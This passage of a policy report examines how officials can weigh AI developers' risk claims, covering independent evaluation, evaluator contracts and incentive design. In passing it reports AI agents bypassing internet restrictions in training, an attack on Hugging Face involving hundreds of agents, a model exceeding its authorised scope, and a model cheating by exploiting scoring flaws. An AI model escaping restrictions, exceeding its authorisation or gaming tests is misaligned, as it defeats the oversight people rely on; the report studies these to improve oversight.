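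When the two sides argued again in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices known for long queues at driving tests, and that it would hold the United States back against China. Kahn thinks Amodei has the stronger argument, since restaurants and carmakers also face safety rules and still compete.

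The accusation looks weak where start-ups are concerned, because a company trying to drive out small competitors would be unlikely to propose exempting them. However, Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether the revenue thresholds spare them the burden.

The case that a warning is strategic looks stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw or repair such a model once it is public. That's true, but the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. In July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict the technology. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according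 to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But Anthropic does propose mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, and no open-weight model could pass a test that requires the developer to be able to cut off misuse. An official should ask how the tests would treat models that developers can't control after release.

The accusers have interests too. LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, an open-source AI company that raised €1 billion in venture capital, according to TechCentral.ie. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) notes that Sacks and others on the White House team come from wealthy parts of the technology industry. These interests don't make the accusers wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make it wrong about cyberattacks.

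### What the companies gave up

Pausing training is better evidence of a developer's sincerity than publishing essays, but the timing of a pause matters. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold until August 28. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In late September the company paused again after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

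These pauses set OpenAI back against its competitors. But they came after its agents had misbehaved outside the company, when lawsuits and investigations were a real prospect, so even a company that cared only about money might have paused. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop after a failure, but it is less clear whether it would stop because of a forecast.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. This is some evidence of an informative warning, because no outsider could have known about the results and OpenAI could have kept quiet and released the model. The evidence is weaker because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, which made the delay cheaper, and because the company was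 under unusual scrutiny at the time. An official could ask to see the test results and compare them with those of models that OpenAI did release.

Anthropic has also taken a step in the other direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that since February 24, 2026, the policy no longer requires a pause when Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The company began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on the same day, perhaps by coincidence.

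Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation. California's penalties for breaking a published framework may have contributed. Anthropic may also have sincerely concluded that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful developer. Its later statements fit that view. In June, in September and, on thezvi's reading, in the S-1, it offered to slow down with others but not alone.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, and Amodei says it forgoes significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, though that policy also fits its argument for export controls. It could probably afford a longer pause, since thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion. Whatever the reason for dropping the pledge, officials should not count on Anthropic to stop on its own while a competitor is close behind.

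### Scoring the cases

| Case | Did it cost the company much? | Could it be proved wrong? | Same message to every audience? | Is the remedy neutral between rivals? | Have outsiders confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | No | Hardly | Evidence missing | Yes: OpenAI withheld only its own model | No: little misuse appeared |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Partly; lost sales unknown | Yes, for attack skill | Evidence missing on private briefings to officials | Partly: chosen partners got early access | Yes for weak networks; unknown for well-defended ones |
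| June essay (2026) | No | Partly | Mostly; more promotional to investors | Doubtful: a joint pause could protect the leaders | Partly, by METR in the autumn |
| Astra's Critical rating (September 2026) | Yes; amount unknown | Yes | Partly: "AGI era" two days later; evidence missing on investors | Yes: OpenAI restricted its own model | Partly; not the full definition |
| September essay (2026) | A little, for evaluators | Partly | Mostly; the S-1 rules out pacing alone | Doubtful: depends on who is exempt | Yes for recent events; no for the forecast |

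One statement can contain claims of very different quality, so adding up each row would be a mistake. METR's investigations support what Amodei wrote in the September essay about faster research and the attack on Hugging Face, so officials can rely on those parts whatever they think of Anthropic's motives. His warning of danger to the internet within a year is an informed opinion. His request for an antitrust waiver comes from an interested party, and his being right about the attack doesn't show that the waiver is a good idea.

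The most important missing information is how much a company loses by holding back a model. Before it does so, somebody there has probably estimated the lost sales and checked whether the company has enough chips to serve the model to customers at all. An official who can obtain records of both will learn more about the company's sincerity than from anything it publishes afterwards.

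## Checking a developer's assessment independently

A company can describe almost any outside involvement as independent evaluation, from an afternoon reading a system card to four months working in the company's office. The table lists the main kinds of check from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Access it needs | Time | Skill | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
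| Reading the published report | Only the report | Hours or days | General scientific training | Contradictions, missing methods, conclusions that don't follow | Whatever the developer left out |
| Reviewing the unredacted report | The full text, and staff to answer questions | Days or weeks | Experience of evaluating AI models | Weak evidence behind a redaction or a confident rating | Wrong or unrepresentative data |
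| Rerunning the developer's tests | The model, prompts, scoring rules and software | One or two weeks | Engineers who can run AI agents | Scoring mistakes and selective reporting | Flaws in the test itself |
| Running new tests on the unreleased model | Early access, preferably with safeguards off | One week to several | Specialists who can design tests | Lack of effort by the developer's testers, and dangers they didn't look for | How staff use the model, and changes after the test |
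| Working inside the company | Logs, training records, code and staff | Weeks or months | Researchers who could do the developer's own safety work | Unreported incidents, and gaps between policy and practice | Whatever the contract excludes or staff are afraid to mention |

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, gives times for three kinds of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with tailored prompts and some expert probing also took one to two weeks, and a full investigation by experts took several weeks. These figures are probably too low today because models now work on much longer tasks. AISI also thought the science of testing was too immature for an outside test to certify that a system is safe.

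Checks that require only public documents are still worth doing, since a reader can use them to find mismatches like the one between Anthropic's November system card and its prospectus.

### What a careful reader can catch

A reader needs to know who ran an evaluation and under what conditions. Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish this in an "audit card" that covers who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The card should also include when the result expires, for instance after substantial further training.

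Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports, of which 12 gave some account of the evaluators' expertise but only three described their background. An official reading the other 17 couldn't tell whether the evaluators had previously worked for the developer. The scores measured openness, not quality. A report that states that nobody reviewed it, and explains why, can get full marks for its account of review. A complete report can therefore still describe a bad evaluation, although it makes the problems easier to spot.

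In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks for the result, the claim that the test was designed to examine, and evidence that the result is valid. The claim might be about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. Knowing the claim is useful because a fair comparison gives every model the same tools and number of attempts, while a test of what one model can do should give it whatever helps it most.

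In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted the company's risk ratings for Claude Opus 4.6 and the mid-July models. However, it found several of the supporting arguments weak and doubted that the July models were still below Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

These reviews were useful even though they didn't change the ratings. A developer that reaches the right rating by a bad argument may reuse that argument for its next model and get the wrong rating.

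A reviewer can't check everything from a document, even when nothing is redacted. A reviewer can see that only 16 people answered a survey, but not how carefully they answered.

### Running the tests again

When outsiders repeat a developer's test, they often confirm the direction of a result but not its size. OpenAI and AISI both found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's success rate was about 61% in OpenAI's test and 93% in AISI's, so a regulator with a limit of 70% would have passed Astra using OpenAI's test and failed it using AISI's.

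METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. METR also published a third value of 71 hours.

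The rule for scoring cheating can multiply the result, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, by more than 20. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers drop those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so under the other two rules the testers have to look at much longer tasks to find where the success rate falls to 50%, and they may not have enough such tasks. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the results from those two rules are hard to use as measurements.

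The best rule depends on what an official wants to know. If they want to know whether the model can do a week of research without help, cheating should count as failure, since the research doesn't get done. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so the low figure could underestimate its ability. For an official worried about control, the cheating itself is the most important result. A developer could also quote the highest figure to investors and the lowest to a regulator without stating anything false, so the official should ask for all three.

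### New tests, and what they found

A new test can show whether a developer's result holds up on a problem the developer didn't choose. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and produced their own papers. The original authors rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

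This fits quite well with Anthropic's more successful experiment on weak supervision, where the agents had a score to improve. In the case studies, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer, and their answers did not convince the researchers. The studies are therefore some evidence that "AI leads 26% of our research" does not mean "AI could do 26% of our papers".

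Two papers are a tiny sample, however, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Anthropic also had more capable models than Opus 4.8 by July. The studies don't contradict OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, because OpenAI claimed only that the system does well-defined tasks under human direction.

AISI's tests confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was good at attacking networks, at least weakly defended ones, but they made OpenAI's alignment results for Astra look less reassuring.

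Sometimes outsiders can't check a developer's assessment because they run out of time or the developer changes the system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes this happening with the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping hackers. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that its own outside testing confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious attempt to get around them. AISI could not verify the final version, so officials could rely on its results for the version it tested but had only OpenAI's report for the version released to customers.

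A developer can avoid this by giving evaluators the final version and enough time to test it before release. If it won't wait, its report should at least list every change made since the outside test.

### Working inside the company

Evaluators inside a company can look for things that no test of a model would reveal, such as logs from an incident or a monitoring system that nobody had switched on, but they may have very little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack first had two days at OpenAI's office. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

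They had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones has an interest here, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

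The investigation still established that about 700 agents had taken part, which nobody could have learned from the published system cards. But it relied on AI, a weakness that will become more common because AI agents produce records much faster than people can read them. Evaluators should have people check a random sample of the reviewing agents' conclusions, including files in which those agents found nothing, and publish the error rate.

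METR had much longer for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. It confirmed that research had sped up but couldn't determine whether the pace had doubled. METR remained uncertain mostly because the evidence was hard to interpret, even with very good access.

### From pledge to contract

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let evaluators publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and both companies then had to write these terms into contracts.

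Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Two measures under discussion were to have employees watch the evaluators work and to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. A contract Reuters saw could already bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

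Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator who leaked how a company trains its best model could save a competitor months of work. But the same training details may explain why a model misbehaves, so a rule that protects all of them could keep evaluators from finding the cause.

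By October 8 the talks with Anthropic had progressed, and a week later the company announced its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons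 in Anthropic's August risk report.

On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The contracts with the clearest public terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
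|---|---|---|---|
| Period | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, and selected tests |
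| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects whom Apollo may speak with | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |

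NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce agrees about its own part of the pilot, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

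The ban on publishing results about internal-only models withholds the information that outsiders are least able to get elsewhere. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An official should ask OpenAI for that version, which will already exist, so the company can't object that it would be too much work to prepare.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This unusual restriction protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also means that when an employee truthfully describes a serious problem, the public could learn little more than that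 OpenAI declined to confirm something.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for success, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed. When OpenAI made the announcement, the two had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, of the company's monitors. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the assessors can't read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that norms for this kind of work don't exist yet and that it intends to deepen access later.

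Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR, but not for every evaluator. Anthropic also set the terms itself and can change them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which officials work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its supervisor or set the supervisor's terms.

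A lawsuit can sometimes obtain evidence that an evaluator can't, because a court can order a company to produce records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the agreement was announced, citing 80 incidents that the attorney general described as a loss of control. But lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong.

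### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to keep the developer happy. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and a workspace. METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

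The American Conservative described the Accenture deal as a $1 billion contract over five years. Tom's Guide instead reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over that period. If so, the fee for evaluating Anthropic could be far less than $1 billion.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may pass that test. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have any other significant business with the developer, and Accenture fails this stricter test. A partner who earns money from selling Claude to customers would have a reason to hope that a colleague's evaluation went well.

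thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's researchers, so he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. If OpenAI disliked Transluce's report, it could decline to go ahead with the larger assessment the two plan for early 2027. A nonprofit whose reputation and fundraising depend on access to leading companies could feel pressured by that possibility.

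### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him in person that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. All three believe OpenAI punished them for their work on safety.

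OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it didn't give details, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It said publicly that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside evaluation.

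Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. Employees can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions, and a company can enforce that rule selectively against people it wants to remove. OpenAI could show the evidence to someone both sides trust, such as a retired judge, without making it public.

Whatever the reason for them, the firings can weaken later evaluations. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who saw these three fired may answer only what they are asked. California's new whistleblower protection wouldn't obviously help, since it covers reports to the attorney general or federal authorities, and METR is neither. Contracts should let evaluators speak to staff privately, as METR proposed the day before Anthropic announced its terms, and should specify what employees may share, so that a company can't decide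 afterwards that someone shared too much.

### The charge of a shared ideology

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies. Some critics worry more about evaluators' beliefs than their money, and have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long seen AI as a possible cause of catastrophe.

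Some of the ties are personal. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson pointed out that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. Companies and safety officials answer that the field is small and that people who have built these models are well placed to test them.

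The charge combines two opposing biases, since friendship with people at a company might make an evaluator too lenient and a long-held fear of AI might make one too severe. METR's record doesn't clearly fit either bias. It has accepted Anthropic's low ratings but has also challenged the company over its threshold, and its 2025 trial of AI programming tools gave a result that would do little to help someone trying to raise alarm about AI.

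But METR, Redwood Research and Apollo may still share assumptions about which dangers matter and how a misaligned model would behave. If so, one mistaken assumption could affect all three evaluations, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who think differently. An official could ask an experienced security firm or a sceptical academic to run the same test. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI for its clients, is one firm from outside the usual group of evaluators, and its head of AI complains that many evaluations look only at performance. Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies review each other's models. Rival companies would be sceptical reviewers, but they would also have a strong motive to find fault or copy ideas.

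### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The factory picked the auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which were randomly chosen to have this arrangement changed.

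For these factories, the researchers and the state regulator made several changes at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent engineers back to a random sample of factories to take the same measurements again.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The remaining factories kept the old system. The researchers had engineers take measurements there too, to compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

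Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and became more honest only where the new rules applied, which is strong evidence that incentives mattered, not just the auditors' character. Factories under the new rules also polluted less.

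The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each would achieve alone. A regulator that copies only the central pool can't expect the full 80%.

The experiment's package would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. An engineer can take a reading in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody can measure "alignment risk" that way. The experiment also had hundreds of factories and many qualified auditors. There are only a few leading AI developers, and evaluators specialise, so a random draw might assign a biosecurity team to assess automated research.

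Paying evaluators from a pool would also suit AI. A state could fund the pool with a fee on large developers, so that evaluators would have no reason to please a particular company. AISI already works a little like this because the British government pays for it, though developers still decide how much access it gets. Illinois will have developers hire their own auditors from 2028, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois could improve on this by drawing up a list of qualified auditors and assigning one to each company.

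Random rechecks can also be used on AI developers' assessments, at least for test results. Suppose a developer reports 40 test results, four of which are wrong in its favour. If an outside evaluator reruns ten of the tests, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one of the four errors is about 70%. If the developer chooses the ten, the chance could be zero. With random selection, the developer also wouldn't know in advance which tests would be rerun, so it would have a reason to report all of them carefully.

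### Boeing and the employees who certified its aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new designs. These employees act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. This saves the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers, and air travel became safer for decades under versions of this system.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Each time, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information. Boeing didn't tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator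 test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers didn't know. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who do certification work and banned companies from interfering with them.

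The Gujarat auditors were outsiders whose income depended on the factories they audited. Boeing's certifiers had excellent access and technical knowledge, but they worked for the company whose design they were judging. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed than either group because METR pays them and they have much of an employee's access. A developer's own risk team is in much the same position as Boeing's certifiers. Regulators could give its members a direct, confidential line to a public official and protect them from dismissal for using it.

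The FAA also had binding standards, the power to refuse to certify an aircraft, and engineers who could challenge the company, all of which few AI regulators have. Delegation still failed when those engineers lost track of what the company was changing. A state office that delegates its checking to evaluators needs at least a few staff who can understand the evaluators' reports and notice what is missing.

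The change to MCAS is perhaps the closest parallel with AI. The FAA's engineers had assessed a weaker system than the one that flew. An outside evaluation of an AI model can go out of date in the same way. Developers should have to tell the evaluator when they add tools or train the model further, and an official who receives an outside report should first check which version of the model it covers.

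## Deciding how much weight an assessment gets

Even after an outside evaluator has checked a developer's assessment, someone has to decide what to do about it. Legislators make part of that decision in advance, when they set the legal effect of a developer's finding. If a finding is doubtful, the official who applies the law then has to weigh that doubt against the consequences of acting on the finding or ignoring it.

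### Four ways to use a developer's classification

Under self-classification, duties such as tighter security begin only when the developer itself finds that it has crossed a threshold. If it reports that it has not reached its threshold for automated AI research, that finding is final. California's law comes close to this. The developer knows the model best and can act on the day its tests finish, and the regulator needs few specialists. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach, but only as a first step. Developers have a reason to favor the rule because it leaves the decision with them.

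A developer can game self-classification by wording its threshold loosely, delaying the finding or choosing what to classify. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold, but it did so in its prospectus, so the announcement would not have triggered any duties that depended on system cards alone.

Legislators could instead make the developer's classification a minimum, which the regulator may raise but not lower. The regulator can then accept high ratings without argument and spend its specialists' time on the low ones. Anthropic comes close to endorsing this rule in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), where it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statute. Campaigners want at least as much. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel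 (2026) calls for binding, independent oversight and says companies can't police themselves.

Developers would still have a reason to give their models low risk ratings at first, because a regulator with a small staff can't challenge every rating. A developer that benefits from alarm about AI could also rate its own model's risk high, knowing the rating might go uncorrected, and then argue that its rivals' models deserve the same restrictions.

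A regulator could also treat the classification as evidence and overrule it when other evidence outweighs it. Of the four rules, only this one lets the regulator correct ratings that overstate the risk as well as those that understate it. How well it works depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove the developer wrong, the developer will usually win, since it holds the data and can decline to run the test that would settle the question.

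Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts. For an existing model, the developer would have to show that its testers thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task couldn't do the dangerous task by another route, and that the testers got the model's best performance. If the developer couldn't show all three, it would have to stop development.

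Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can study how attackers work. They see no way at present to justify them for a model that acts on its own, because it might find ways to cause harm that no person would notice. Their rule would therefore come close to halting frontier development today if it were applied to loss of control. Some legislators may want that, but they should understand this effect before they vote for the rule.

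The remaining option is to make duties depend on computing power or revenue, so that the classification matters little. Illinois will do this with its annual audit, which every large developer will need however it rates its models. The best argument for this option is that the German banks' risk estimates were fairly accurate when nothing depended on them. State legislators already use size to decide which companies their laws cover, and small companies have reason to prefer a rule that exempts them.

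A developer can game a size rule by keeping its training just below the threshold. More capable models can also fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If developers halve the computing power they need for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by an equally capable one that takes 5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. A company also gets no credit under a size rule for having made its model safer.

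A legislature can combine these rules. Size is the best trigger for duties to test and report, because a developer shouldn't be able to escape testing by publishing a reassuring result. If a developer rates a risk as high, that should be enough to start cheap, reversible safeguards at once, such as closer monitoring. Before taking an expensive step, such as stopping a release, the regulator should weigh the rating against other evidence and give its reasons in writing.

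### Believing admissions and checking reassurance

Officials are often told to believe admissions of danger and verify claims of safety, but this advice works less well when a developer can gain from either message. It saves effort because people seldom say things that hurt them unless those things are true, and it would work well if developers gained only from looking safe. Following it also changes what developers choose to say.

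Suppose restrictions on a dangerous model cost its developer $100 million, and two developers privately discover that their models are dangerous. One admits it and pays the $100 million, while the other claims its model is safe. If the regulator's checks catch a quarter of such false claims, the developer that lied expects to pay only $25 million. The regulator's system therefore makes honesty $75 million more expensive, on average, than lying.

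A developer that expects officials to act on any bad news also has a reason not to look for it, as in the earlier example of the free test. If officials accept bad news without checking it, a developer that benefits from sounding dangerous can gain attention, or rules that burden its rivals, from a warning that a simple test might have disproved.

Officials can avoid much of this by checking any claim that would change their decision, whether it would make them stricter or more lenient, and by responding only modestly to unverified admissions. If a developer admits a danger, officials might inspect it within two weeks and monitor it more closely until then, imposing tougher restrictions only if the inspection confirms the danger. Four other remedies change what a developer gains by being honest.

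**Penalties for false statements.** In the example, lying would cost as much as candour if 0.25 × ($100 million + fine) = $100 million. That requires a fine of $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Fines that large would probably make companies write less, and a court would want proof that the developer knew its statement was false. Penalties therefore work best on facts a court can establish, such as whether a test took place, how many runs it included and whether the developer left out a result. California's rule covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general, so a developer that invented a danger could in principle be fined too.

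**Protection for early disclosure.** If a developer that comes forward loses only half as much, because it can choose its own fix or because its restrictions end sooner, a fine of $100 million would be enough to make lying unattractive. The protection shouldn't cover damage the model does. Brakel warns governments against building a "liability shield" for AI companies, but protecting disclosure doesn't require one. A regulator can waive the fine for a missed test that a developer reports itself, while anyone whose systems the developer's agents broke into can still sue.

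Whistleblowers can raise the chance that a regulator catches a developer's false claim. If their reports doubled that chance from a quarter to a half, and early disclosure still halved the cost, a developer that lied would expect to pay $50 million even without a fine, the same as an honest one. A chance of a half is optimistic while California's new whistleblower protections leave out most employees. Legislators could extend the protections to more staff. They could also cover reports made to an approved outside evaluator, since an engineer who thinks a test was badly designed may not see that as a matter for the attorney general.

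If the law specifies a test and requires developers to report the result whatever it shows, a developer can no longer protect itself by not knowing. The duty has to cover every developer above a certain size, because a duty that applied only to those that had admitted a danger would discourage them from admitting one. A developer could still comply with a half-hearted test, so the law should also require it to report how many attempts the model got, with which tools and how much staff time, and should let an outside evaluator rerun a random sample.

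The dollar figures are invented and leave out companies' non-financial reasons to be honest, but they show that the remedies depend on each other. A fine does little if nobody detects false claims, and a whistleblower has little to report if the company never ran the test.

### When doubt should change the decision

An official who suspects that a warning is strategic may not need to act differently. Suppose delaying a release loses 1 unit of benefit but fully prevents a harm of H units, which will occur only if the model is high-risk. If p is the chance that the model is high-risk, the expected harm without a delay is p × H, so delaying is worthwhile when p is greater than 1/H.

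In the earlier example about warnings, p was 67% when few developers of low-risk models issued warnings and 17% when half of them did. If the harm would be 20 times as bad as a delay, the official should delay the release whenever p is above 5%, which it is in both cases. If the harm would be only four times as bad, the threshold is 25%, so the official should delay at 67% and allow the release at 17%. Suspecting that half the developers of low-risk models issue warnings would then reverse the decision.

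The official could also pay for a check before deciding. If H is 4 and p is 67%, delaying without a check means a loss of 1. With a perfect check, the official would delay only if the model was high-risk, for an average loss of 0.67, so the check is worth about 0.33. If p is 17%, allowing the release without a check means an expected loss of 4 × 0.17, or about 0.67. A perfect check would reduce that to 0.17, so it is worth about 0.5.

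The table adds the 27% that applies when the official can't tell which kind of warning it is.

| Chance of high risk | Harm is 20 times the cost of delay | Harm is 4 times the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
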